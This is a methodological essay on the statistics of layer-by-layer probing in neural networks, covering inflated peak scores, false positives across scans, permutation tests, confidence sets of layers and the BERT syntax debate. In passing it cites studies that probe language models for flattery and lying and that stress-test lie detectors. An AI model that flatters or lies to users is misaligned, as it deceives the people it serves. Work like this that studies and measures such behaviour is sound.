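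In practice, the layers' errors are correlated, because all the probes are tested on the same 400 items and adjacent layers hold similar vectors. An unusually hard batch of items therefore lowers every score. If the errors of any two layers correlate at 0.75, the layers share three quarters of the variance, which moves all the scores up or down together without changing which layer scores highest. Only the remaining quarter creates differences between layers. A quarter of the variance corresponds to half the standard error, so the excess halves and the peak averages about 0.821.

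The choice of layer is no more reliable than before. Each layer still has a 1 in 32 chance of scoring highest, and two researchers with separate test sets would name the same layer 1 time in 32. With 40,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.002 and the inflation to 0.004 or less, but which layer scores highest is still random.

Even when one layer really is better, another can score higher by chance. Suppose one layer has a true accuracy of 0.82 and the other 31 have 0.80. With 400 items and independent errors, the better layer scores highest only about 17% of the time. If the errors correlate at 0.75 across layers, it scores highest about 48% of the time, because shared errors don't change the layers' ranking.

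### False positives across a scan

Some studies use a scan to find the layers where a probe beats guessing. If the concept is absent everywhere, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of 32 independent tests passes is

1 − 0.95³² = 0.81

Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, measured this rate in Boltz-1, a 48-layer network that predicts protein structures. They trained probes to find the parts of a protein that form a binding pocket. They then shuffled the labels within each protein to remove any real signal and refitted the probes at every layer, repeating this 100 times. Accepting any single layer that passed a 5% threshold gave a false positive in about 70% of these shuffled scans. The rate would be 91% for 48 independent tests. At 70%, the scan was equivalent to about 23 independent tests by this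 measure.

A common safeguard is to require several adjacent layers to pass. If layers were independent, three passes in a row would occur in fewer than 1% of shuffled scans. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues found them in 12% to 17% of shuffled scans of a protein model, and five in a row in 4% to 7%. Correlation between layers makes a false positive somewhere in the scan less likely, but it also groups false positives into runs, which look more convincing than a single one. In simulated data with strongly correlated layers and a weak signal that began at layer 20 of 65, the three-layer rule placed the beginning at layer 1. The rates could differ in a language model, but its layers should also be correlated, because each one also adds to a running vector.

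### Why the true number of options is larger

Researchers usually choose other settings as well as the layer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) considers three kinds of probe and three ways of taking activations from the tokens: the last token, the average over tokens, or all tokens. On a 32-layer model, there would be 288 combinations of layer, probe and token method. The researchers tried fewer because they first shortlisted five layers and then tuned the other settings.

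Scans of attention heads are larger still. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looks for heads that matter for both flattery and lying. Its models include Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, and Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120. The table extends the worked example to searches of different sizes, assuming every option has a true score of 0.80 and is tested on 400 items.

| Options | Example | Average best score | Chance of at least one false positive at 5% |
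|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Layers of BERT | 0.833 | 46% |
| 32 | Layers of a mid-sized model | 0.841 | 81% |
| 80 | Layers of a large model | 0.849 | 98% |
| 288 | 32 layers, 3 probes, 3 token choices | 0.857 | Over 99.9% |
| 5,120 | Heads of Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume independent errors, so they are upper limits for options whose errors correlate positively. Moving from 32 layers to 5,120 heads less than doubles the excess in the best score, but it raises the expected number of false positives from 1.6 to 256. Cutting the test set from 400 items to 100 doubles the excess on its own, so a small test set matters more for score inflation than a long list of options.

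Testing several prompts also adds options if the researcher picks a new layer for each. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical questions in four styles of wording. The average gap between styles was 0.095 AUROC when the best-scoring layer was picked separately for each style, and 0.160 when one layer per model was picked using only textbook-style questions. Some of that difference may be real, since the best layer could depend on the style. But someone who deploys the probe may not know which style to expect, and in that case the smaller gap is too optimistic.

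### How much inflation researchers have measured

The largest measured effects come from models of EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, rather than from language models. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) probed the internal stages of six EEG networks, using trained and untrained versions of each on three datasets, for a total of 36 combinations. For each combination, it compared the highest test score of any stage with the test score of the stage that did best on separate validation data. The stage chosen on validation data scored 0.034 lower on average and 0.191 lower in the worst case.

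Choosing the stage on test data instead of validation data also changed conclusions. In 9 of the 36 combinations, the best stage on the test data beat the network's output stage, while the stage chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output. Because the output stage is itself a candidate, a study that picks the best stage on test data will always find one that scores at least as well as the output, whatever the network is like.

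The drop averages 0.034 but differs widely between datasets. Averaged over the published results for each dataset, it is 0.075 for Alzheimer's detection, compared with 0.016 and 0.011 for the two datasets on imagined movement. The Alzheimer's test set has 159 recordings from only four people, while the other two have 1,152 and 2,600 recordings. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so these 159 provide far less independent evidence than recordings from 159 people would.

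*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) illustrates how noisy results from small groups of patients can be. When the researchers shuffled the participants' labels in one Alzheimer's comparison, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.507, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but with a standard deviation of 0.114. If 12 layers performed at chance with independent errors of that size, the highest AUROC among them would average about 0.69.

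Selection optimism also explains only part of the drop that Jeon and colleagues measured. The drop grows when the test score is lucky, but also when the validation data lead to a poor choice of stage. Their example of a reversal, a network called LuMamba on the Alzheimer's data, looks like the second case. Its best stage beat the output by only 0.006, so there was little inflation to remove, yet the stage chosen on validation data scored 0.139 below the output.

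Choosing a layer by validation can also fail in language models. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), validation picked layers 4 and 5 of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B for two of the lie detectors, and at those layers the detectors performed poorly or close to chance on most evaluations.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found much less inflation. They probed 16 language models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, at 12 layers per model and with 800 examples for each of eleven tasks. They split the examples into three parts and, for each part, chose the layer that did best on the other two and scored it on that part. The usual peak, which is the highest score across layers, exceeded the score from this procedure by between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task. The inflation was no greater in deeper models than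 in shallow ones. The true inflation could be slightly larger, because the probes used to choose the layer were trained partly on the examples later used to test it.

These numbers are close to what the arithmetic predicts. With 12 equal layers, 800 examples and an accuracy of 0.80, picking the best layer is expected to inflate the result by 0.023 if the layers' errors are independent and by 0.012 if they correlate at 0.75. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) used a stricter form of cross-validation to estimate the inflation for a method that combines several layers to detect a model's false statements, and reports a similar size, at most 0.010.

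The gap between the EEG results and the language results therefore has more to do with the test data than with the networks. Language researchers can usually generate hundreds or thousands of separate examples, while a clinical dataset may have a handful of patients. Picking the best layer also inflates the result less when one layer is clearly better than the rest, because chance then has little effect on which layer is picked. The inflation is smaller for high accuracies too, because their standard errors are smaller. With 400 items, the standard error at an accuracy of 0.99 is 0.005, a quarter of its value at 0.80.

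For a language-model probe with several hundred independent examples, I expect the reported peak to be too high by a point or two at most. This is a serious problem for a claim about which layer a concept is in, because neighbouring layers often differ by no more than that, but it rarely threatens the claim that the concept is readable.

### When the score is right but the layer is arbitrary

Low inflation does not by itself show that a peak is stable. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five model variants arithmetic problems, some with an error planted in an earlier step, and trained probes at every layer to detect the error. The best probe for each variant reached an AUROC above 0.98, which leaves almost no room for inflation. Holding out whole problems changed the scores by at most 0.003.

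The best layer is much less stable, so these results are good evidence that the error is readable but not that it is located in a particular layer. For Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the best layer for the last token's vector is 22 in one analysis, 26 in another and 27 in a third, with scores of 0.994, 0.995 and 0.991. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the best layer is 15 with the last token's vector and 31 with the average over tokens, with scores of 0.993 and 0.997.

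Goel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the peak moves deeper as models grow, from 39% of the depth in a 3-billion-parameter Llama to 64% in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen. Their other models don't fit that trend. The largest one, Llama-3.1-8B, peaks at 47% by the same measure, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen peaks at 61%. With scores this close together, I would not draw conclusions from the differences.

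*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) shows the extreme case. In the easier of its two conditions, probes for social bias in GPT-2 Small and BERT scored close to 1 at every depth, so which layer scored highest is uninformative. In the harder condition the layers did differ, and the last layer was never the best in eight combinations of model and type of bias. This is weak evidence that the last layer is worse, because if all 12 layers were equally good, there would still be about a 50% chance that the last one was never the best. The size of the best layer's advantage over the last is better evidence, and it ranged from under 1 point in one combination to 6 points in another.

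The best-scoring layer can change even in a careful analysis. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared three models on three concepts, and in all nine cases the 95% interval for the layer it had used overlapped the interval for the best layer. When each layer's probe direction was chosen on one half of the held-out data and scored on the other, the best layer changed in one case, sentiment in Llama, where layer 16 scored 0.002 higher than layer 14.

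### The dead salmon argument

The best-known warning about searching many places at once comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. A typical fMRI scan has about 130,000 voxels, the small cubes that make up the image, so even a strict threshold of 1 in 1,000 would let about 130 through by chance. The analysis found active clusters in the salmon's brain cavity and spinal column, which disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

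In Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Bennett describes his target as "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics". His group surveyed six major journals and found uncorrected statistics in 25% to 30% of the fMRI articles published in 2008.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks, replacing the fish with a BERT model whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and looked for correlations between the sentences' sentiment and the main axes of variation at each layer. Some correlations passed the 5% threshold, and a simple probe also beat guessing. The researchers left out the correction on purpose, so the result shows what a careless analysis would return but is little evidence of how careless published work is.

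The paper calls this the easy case, because a correction for multiple comparisons removes it. The harder case involves effects that are large compared with guessing but not compared with a random network. In a second experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomly initialized copies. For part of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies.

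The paper separates chance errors, which corrections and larger samples can reduce, from three non-statistical problems. First, every available explanation may fit badly. Second, the researcher may have measured something other than what the claim is about, for example by treating a concept's readability as evidence that the network computes it. Third, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, which the paper calls non-identifiability and describes as the deepest problem. Its smallest example is an OR gate, in which either of two parts, A or B, is enough to produce the output. "The output comes from A" and "the output comes from B" both reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, and no amount of ordinary input data can decide between them.

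### How far the brain-imaging analogy holds

Part of the analogy with brain imaging fits layer scans well. Neighbouring layers have correlated errors, as neighbouring voxels do, and Rahimimovassagh and colleagues point out that imaging researchers already knew the hazard this creates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that some imaging studies produced spuriously strong correlations between brain and behaviour because their analyses were not independent. Choosing a layer by its test score and then reporting that score is the same kind of mistake, so those studies are a closer parallel to layer selection than the dead salmon scan is.

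The comparison is weaker on the number of tests. At the 5% level, testing 130,000 voxels would produce 6,500 false positives on average, while testing 32 layers would produce 1.6. Testing every attention head in a large model would produce a number between the two.

A more important difference is that the salmon experiment concerns whether there is any signal at all, which nobody doubts in most layer scans. When probes score above 0.95 at twenty layers in a row, all twenty will survive a correction for 32 tests. The correction will not help to decide which of them is best, because that requires comparing the layers with each other.

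The dead salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so every active voxel was a mistake. A random BERT does contain information about its input, because each word has its own embedding and much of that information survives the random layers, a point the paper makes about part of speech. A probe that succeeds on a random BERT has therefore found something real, and the error is attributing it to computation the model has learned.

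*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) shows that passing a correction for picking the best layer can settle little. The study scanned 21 layers for a signal of conflict between a model's context and its memory. The best layers reached AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on two comparisons, and a permutation test with this correction gave the smallest possible p-value, 0.0005. The researchers then compared the probes with 2,000 random directions. At many layers, the probe's score was within the range of scores from random directions. Even an AUROC of 0.18 at layer 11, which looks like a strong reversed signal, was within that range.

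Non-identifiability is the problem that applies most directly to layer scans. In the example of 32 equal layers, no single layer is best, and testing on 40,000 items would not change that. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one arbitrarily, which for a layer scan means reporting a band of layers.

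## How to test whether a peak layer is real

A researcher can turn the highest point of a layer profile into a checkable claim in five steps:

1. State the claim, and how far off the layer may be, before running the scan.
2. Choose the layer on one part of the data and score it on another.
3. Check that the peak is higher than the best of many layers would be by chance.
4. Check that the peak layer beats the other layers.
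5. Repeat the scan on new models.

### State the claim and its tolerance

A testable claim specifies the model, the dataset, the measurement, the token position, a range of layers and a margin. An example is "In this 32-layer model, a linear probe for truth at the last token scores highest at a layer from 13 to 17, and scores at least 0.02 higher there than at any layer outside that range." A new scan can contradict this if the peak is elsewhere or the margin is smaller. "Truth is in the middle layers" is much harder to contradict because it gives no exact range or margin.

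Two layer-by-layer scans for part of speech in BERT show the problem with vague claims. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) reports results that agree with a 2019 study, which it describes as finding syntax in BERT's earlier layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a peak in the middle layers and cites the same 2019 study as agreeing. Without a stated tolerance for how far the peak can shift, both results count as replications.

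### Choose the layer on one split and score it on another

The simplest design divides the data into three parts. The researcher trains a probe at every layer on the first part, picks the best layer on the second, and scores only that layer on the third. This keeps the choice of the best layer from inflating the reported score. If data are scarce, the researcher can repeat the procedure, rotating the roles of the three parts.

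In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, a 64-layer model, and trained probes to identify the sentence. For a test on the untrained network, they chose the probe's layer using two random data seeds and scored it on a third, in all three combinations. They chose layer 60 each time. They warn that the three scores are not independent experiments, because the seeds are reused. The agreement on layer 60 is also weaker evidence than three independent choices would be, since any two of the choices share a seed.

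It helps to report how often the same location scores highest across random splits of the data. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) scored each of Mistral-7B's 1,024 attention heads on how closely the distances between demographic groups in its output matched the differences between those groups' answers in real surveys. Robbani split the groups in half at random 200 times, choosing the best head on one half and scoring it on the other. For groups defined by religion and party, the same head was chosen in 87 of the 200 splits. For groups defined by race and religion, no head was chosen in more than 22, so naming a single head would be close to arbitrary.

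A held-out score is an honest estimate, but the layer may still be an arbitrary choice, as in the example of 32 equal layers.

### The max-statistic permutation test

The next step asks how high the best layer would score if the activations held no information about the labels. The max-statistic permutation test answers this by repeating the whole scan on shuffled labels:

1. Run the scan with the real labels and record the highest score.
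2. Shuffle the labels, using the same shuffle at every layer.
3. Retrain the probe at every layer on the shuffled labels and record the highest score, whichever layer it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled scans that match or beat the real peak) / (1 + number of shuffled scans).

If 4 of 999 shuffled scans reach the real peak, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that this formula is valid for any number of shuffles, and that the number of shuffles only limits how small p can get. The smallest possible p is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

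Taking the highest score from each shuffled scan corrects for having searched many layers. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, close to guessing. But the best layer averaged about 0.56 across 16 combinations of model and wording style, and reached 0.622 in one of them. A peak of 0.60 with the true labels would therefore look convincing next to the 0.488 average but not next to those maxima. The study's scores with the true labels, 0.71 to 0.77, are well above both.

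Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the correlation between layers. The common alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of layers, which is safe but too strict when layers are strongly correlated.

Retraining the probe matters because fitting it adds uncertainty to the score. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. In simulations with nothing to detect, a test that kept the trained probe fixed gave false positives in 3.0% to 8.7% of runs. Shuffling and retraining gave false positives in 2.0% to 2.5%, below the 5% threshold.

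Retraining can be slow, since 1,000 shuffles of a 32-layer scan with five-fold cross-validation require 160,000 probes. Braun avoids most of this work by using ridge regression, a linear method whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. The matrix is computed once per layer and data split, and each shuffle then takes one multiplication. Logistic regression, the more common choice for probes, has to be retrained for each shuffle.

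### A max-statistic test on 32 layers

The same test works for interventions. Robbani gave Mistral-7B survey questions along with a description of the respondent, such as their race and political ideology. At the tokens that state this identity, Robbani replaced the output of every attention head in one layer with its output for a different group. Robbani then measured how far the model's predicted answers moved towards the second group's real survey answers.

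Robbani repeated this at each of the 32 layers, for six ways of defining groups. Each way had 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair, or 240 items.

Robbani's test uses random sign flips because there are no labels to shuffle. If a layer has no special effect, patching it should do better than patching a randomly chosen layer about as often as it does worse. Robbani therefore randomly flipped the sign of the difference between the two results for each item, using the same flip at all 32 layers. Each layer's t-statistic is its mean difference divided by the standard error, and the test keeps the largest of the 32.

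| Groups defined by | Best layer (items) | p, 240 items | p, 12 pairs | p at layer 11 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 11 | 0.0005 | 0.066 | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.122 | 0.27 |
| Age and party | 15 | 0.015 | 0.266 | 0.022 |
| Religion and party | 8 | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.15 |
| Education and income | 9 | 0.14 | 0.822 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 14 | 0.18 | 0.524 | 0.11 |

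The 20 questions about each pair involve the same two groups, so they are not independent. Robbani's main test therefore averages them and flips the signs of the 12 pair averages, checking all 4,096 combinations. None of the six scans has a significant peak in this test, while four do in a test that treats the 240 items as independent.

The last column also uses the 12 pairs, but it tests only layer 11, which Robbani had chosen before the scan because a head there scored well on the survey comparison. For race and ideology, the effect at layer 11 has a p-value of 0.0020 when that layer is tested alone and 0.066 when it is treated as the strongest of 32 scanned layers. The data and the t-statistic are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from correcting for the search across layers. The result for layer 11 alone also remains significant after correcting for the study's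 12 fixed-layer tests. However, the effect is tiny. Shifts in the scan were at most about 0.012, compared with a typical prediction error of about 0.37.

Robbani also describes three cases in which the layer with the largest average shift failed the test while a smaller, steadier one passed. Only two fit that description:

- For race and religion, layer 7 shifted the answers by 0.0030 and failed, while layer 1 shifted them by 0.0010 and passed.
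- For religion and party, layers 11 and 12 had the largest shifts, but layer 8 passed.
- For education and income, the layer with the largest shift failed, and so did every other layer.

Both passes occur in the test on 240 items but not in the test on 12 pairs. These cases are a good reason not to pick a layer by its average effect alone, but they do not show that layer 1 or layer 8 is the right location.

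### Why clustering matters so much

Items that share a source, like the EEG recordings from one person, form a cluster. If n items come in clusters of m, and items in the same cluster correlate at r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent items. With 240 items in clusters of 20, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces them to about 83, and a correlation of 0.3 to about 36. In the second case, asking 40 questions per pair instead of 20 would raise the figure only to 38, while doubling the number of pairs would raise it to 72. Robbani likewise concludes that a follow-up needs more pairs rather than more questions.

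Clusters are easy to miss in language data. Sentences built from one template form a cluster, as do facts about one person or the tokens in one document. A permutation test has to account for these clusters. If every item in a cluster has the same label, the test should shuffle labels between whole clusters. If labels vary within a cluster, the test can shuffle them inside it, as Rahimimovassagh and colleagues did within each protein.

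The number of clusters also limits how small the p-value from a sign-flip test can be. With five clusters, there are only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, no matter how many items each cluster contains.

### A significant peak is not yet a location

Several layers may pass the max-statistic test. Even if layer 15 passes and layer 14 narrowly fails, their scores may be almost the same, so the two have to be compared directly.

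Suppose probes at layers A and B are tested on the same 400 items. On 22 items only A is right, on 14 only B is right, and on the other 364 they are both right or both wrong. The gap in accuracy is

(22 − 14) / 400 = 0.02

and its standard error is

√(22 + 14 − (22 − 14)² / 400) / 400 = 0.015

The gap is only 1.3 standard errors. If the layers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time. Testing both layers on the same items already reduces the standard error, which would be 0.028 with separate test sets and accuracies near 0.80.

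If the layers still disagree on 9% of items, testing about 900 items reduces the standard error of the gap between them to 0.01. A true gap of 0.02 would then be significant only about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,750 items. Many layer scans use too few items to distinguish neighbouring layers.

The comparison should use data that was not used to choose A, because a layer picked for its high score has an unfair advantage on the same items. It should also account for the number of comparisons, since a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested every pair of layers in GPT-2 and Mistral on how well they predict people's brain activity. For each pair, it calculated the difference in accuracy within each participant and flipped the signs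 at random, which is equivalent to swapping the two layers' labels. This is a sound way to compare two layers, but the study corrected for its 416 brain regions separately for each pair and did not correct for the number of pairs.

### A confidence set of layers

Instead of naming one winner, a researcher can report every layer that the data have not ruled out as the best. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, give a method for choosing among any set of options, such as models or medical treatments. Applied to layers, it works like this:

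1. Split the test items into two halves.
2. For each layer, use one half to find its strongest rival among the other layers.
3. Use the other half to test whether that rival really beats the layer, comparing them item by item.
4. Keep the layer unless the rival wins by more than 1.645 standard errors.

The layers that remain form a 95% confidence set. With enough data, any layer that is truly best has at least a 95% chance of being in it. The test compares each layer with only one other, chosen on separate data, so this guarantee holds for any number of layers. It also holds when layers tie or their scores are strongly correlated, both of which are common in layer scans. If all 32 layers were equally good, the set would contain about 30 of them on average, correctly showing that the data do not identify a single best layer.

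The method is less sensitive because it uses only half the items for the final test. In the example above, 200 items would give a standard error of 0.021, so layer A would have to lead by about 0.035 to eliminate layer B. If several layers tie for best, the 95% guarantee applies to each of them separately, not to all of them together. Kim and Ramdas offer a variant that guarantees coverage of all of them together. An older method with the same aim, the model confidence set, tends to give very wide sets and is slow to run.

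If the test items are clustered, their scores should be averaged within each cluster before computing the confidence set of layers. The set describes only the probes that were trained, so it is worth retraining them on different data to see whether it changes. It can also have gaps. If it contains layers 4 and 36 but not layer 20, the profile may have two peaks, which a single range would hide.

### Where the bootstrap fails

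Another common way to express uncertainty is a bootstrap interval for the peak. The researcher draws items at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, then reruns the scan and records the peak layer. After thousands of repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of the recorded peaks. Training and test items have to be drawn separately, because otherwise copies of one item can end up in both.

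Bootstrapping the peak layer works when one layer is clearly best, but it can fail when the layers score about the same. If 32 layers are equally good, one will still score highest in the observed data by chance. The bootstrap treats the observed scores as the true ones, so that layer comes out highest in too many resamples, and the interval for the peak layer tends to be too narrow.

Finding a peak layer is a ranking problem, which statisticians have studied in schools and other institutions. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, found that the ordinary bootstrap understates the uncertainty in school rankings. Drawing samples about a third as large as the original made the intervals 58% longer on average. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrap intervals for ranks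 because they are too short when the differences are small. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) recommends building intervals for the differences between options and deriving the ranks from those. For a layer scan, that means estimating the gaps between layers rather than counting how often each layer ranks first.

### What the fake-citation study resampled

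*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports bootstrap intervals for peak layers in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers. The model generated references on 50 computer science topics. For each field of a reference, such as its title or year, probes at different layers predicted whether the model had got that field wrong.

| Field | Peak layer | Median in bootstrap | 95% interval |
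|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2 | 2 | 2–2 |
| Authors | 46 | 46 | 44–46 |
| DOI (the paper's identifier) | 48 | 48 | 46–48 |
| Title | 64 | 64 | 62–64 |
| Venue | 4 | 36 | 4–48 |

Most of these intervals are very narrow, possibly because the bootstrap varied only the random noise used to break ties. Its description includes 10,000 resamples with noise of standard deviation 0.001, but no resampling of references or topics. If only the noise varied, the intervals show which layers scored within about 0.003 of the top, but not how far the peak might move with new references.

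The peak layer could move a lot depending on which topics are sampled. Chen and colleagues sensibly kept all references on a topic together when they split the data, which left about ten topics for testing. The model's accuracy on titles ranges from near 0% on some topics to over 90% on others, so a bootstrap that resampled whole topics would probably give much wider intervals. The DOI result is especially doubtful because Chen and colleagues describe its profile as nearly flat but still report an interval of 46 to 48.

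The venue result shows that even this little noise can move the peak of a flat profile by many layers. The observed peak is layer 4, but at least half of the resamples put it at layer 36 or later. The paper states that the intervals for four of the five fields do not overlap, but those for authors and DOI both include layer 46.

Some of the differences between fields may still be real. The year probe falls from 0.830 at layer 2 to 0.790 near the end, while the authors probe rises from 0.892 at layer 8 to 0.935 at layer 46. These changes of about four points are far larger than the noise that the researchers added, but only resampling by topic would show whether they exceed the variation between topics.

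### Controls

A peak can pass all these statistical tests and still be misinterpreted. Four controls help to rule out other explanations.

Running the whole procedure on shuffled labels shows what it returns when there is nothing to find. If held-out scores on shuffled labels average clearly above chance, information is usually leaking from the training data into the test data.

**Control tasks** measure how much a probe can learn by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang introduced the method in 2019, and Ferreira and colleagues explain it. In the version for part of speech, each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If early layers make individual words easier to recognize, they help with memorizing too, and selectivity may peak at a later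 layer than accuracy does.

Probing an **untrained model** shows how much of a score depends on training. Rubin and colleagues found that a probe on the untrained OLMo network identified the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels and 11.1% for guessing. A test with shuffled labels alone could not have shown that the signal was there before training.

A test should therefore measure how much better a probe does on the trained model than on an untrained one at the same layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* made this comparison in Pythia-160M, using probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from the model's representation of its name. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. When the researchers kept the embeddings but randomized all the layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's advantage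 was clearest in the final layers, even though much of the information was already in the embeddings.

Testing other concepts shows whether a peak is specific to the concept in question. If ten unrelated concepts all peak between layers 14 and 18, the likely explanation is a general property of those layers, such as having vectors that linear probes separate easily. A peak at layer 16 for an eleventh concept would then not be evidence of anything specific to that concept. In Robbani's results, one head in layer 11 matched the survey data for all six ways of defining groups, so it cannot support a claim that the model represents age in layer 11.

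Researchers should probe the concepts on the same tokens. Chen and colleagues found peaks from layer 2 to layer 64, which suggests that the model they tested has no single peak layer for all concepts. But they probed each concept only on its own field, so the peaks could differ because some fields contain digits and others contain names.

Braun measured how much probe accuracy can vary across layers when the concept of interest is absent. As a control, Braun split texts the model had supposedly never seen into two groups with different surface features, then trained probes to tell them apart. In one such comparison on a real model, accuracy varied by 29.1 points across layers. In simulations where surface differences became easier to read in deeper layers, assuming that accuracy would be flat without the concept gave false positives up to 72% of the time. Subtracting the control's accuracy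 at each layer reduced this to 5%.

But the control profile is also an estimate. In Braun's tests on real models, its variation between random splits was 1.3 to 1.56 times that of the results from shuffled labels. Including that uncertainty raised the study's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A comparison with other concepts therefore needs enough concepts, and enough data on each, to show how much their profiles vary.

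### Repeat on new models

The tests so far check a peak within one trained model. Repeating them with new items or a new probe seed can show that the analysis is stable, but a claim about language models in general needs to be tested on other models, including ones pretrained from a different seed.

Whether a replication succeeds depends on the stated tolerance. Robbani repeated the search for a head that matches the survey data on three versions of Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. As in Mistral, one head did well for most kinds of group, and it was the same head in all three versions. But it was in layer 33, about nine tenths of the way through the model, while Mistral's was in layer 11, about a third of the way through. Robbani counts this as a replication, with the head in a different layer in each model family. That is reasonable for the claim that such a head exists, but a claim that it sits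 in the first half of the network would have failed. The three Qwen versions also share their original pretraining, so their agreement on layer 33 is closer to one confirmation than to three.

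## Syntax in the middle layers of BERT and later models

Two studies from 2019 spread the idea that BERT represents syntax in its middle layers. They also made the stronger claim that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline, in which one program labels parts of speech, the next parses the sentence and later ones work out its meaning. Later evidence supports only part of this. Probes usually recover grammatical structure best from layers near the middle of a BERT model, but the best layer depends on the task, the metric and the model. The evidence that BERT represents meaning in later layers than syntax is much weaker.

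### Eight tasks and two ways to average layers

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed BERT for eight kinds of information:

- part of speech
- constituents (the type of a phrase, such as noun phrase)
- dependencies (the grammatical relation between two words, such as verb and object)
- entities (people, organizations, places)
- semantic roles (who did what to whom)
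- coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing)
- semantic proto-roles (finer properties of a role, such as whether a participant acted on purpose)
- relations between two nouns, such as a thing and its destination

They kept BERT's weights fixed and gave each probe only the vectors of the words in question. Their main results come from BERT-large, which has 24 layers plus the embeddings, which are counted as layer 0.

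Instead of scanning layer by layer, Tenney and colleagues let one probe draw on all the layers at once, through a weighted sum:

h = γ × [s(0) h(0) + s(1) h(1) + … + s(24) h(24)]

Here h(l) is a word's vector at layer l, and γ is a scaling factor. The mixing weights s(l) are positive and add up to 1, and the probe learns them during training. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

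centre of gravity = Σ l × s(l)

If a probe puts all its weight on layer 6, the centre of gravity is 6. The centre is 12 if the probe weights all 25 sets of vectors equally, or if it splits its weight evenly between layers 0 and 24. A centre near the middle of the model is therefore weak evidence that the information is concentrated there.

Their other measure uses a series of probes for each task. The first sees only the embeddings, the next also sees layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. The gain from layer l is the improvement when the probe can use that layer too:

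Δ(l) = score(l) − score(l−1)

The expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains, leaving out layer 0:

expected layer = Σ l × Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

Suppose a probe scores 80 with the embeddings alone, 88 after layer 1 is added, and 90 after layer 10 is added, and no other layer changes the score. The expected layer is (1 × 8 + 10 × 2) / 10 = 2.8, although adding layers 2 and 3 made no difference.

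Tenney and colleagues find the same order with both measures, with parts of speech first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. But the two measures give quite different depths. For many tasks, the gains are largest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They attribute the early gains to shallow statistics that let a probe guess many cases correctly. At layer 0, the probe already labeled 89% of parts of speech correctly.

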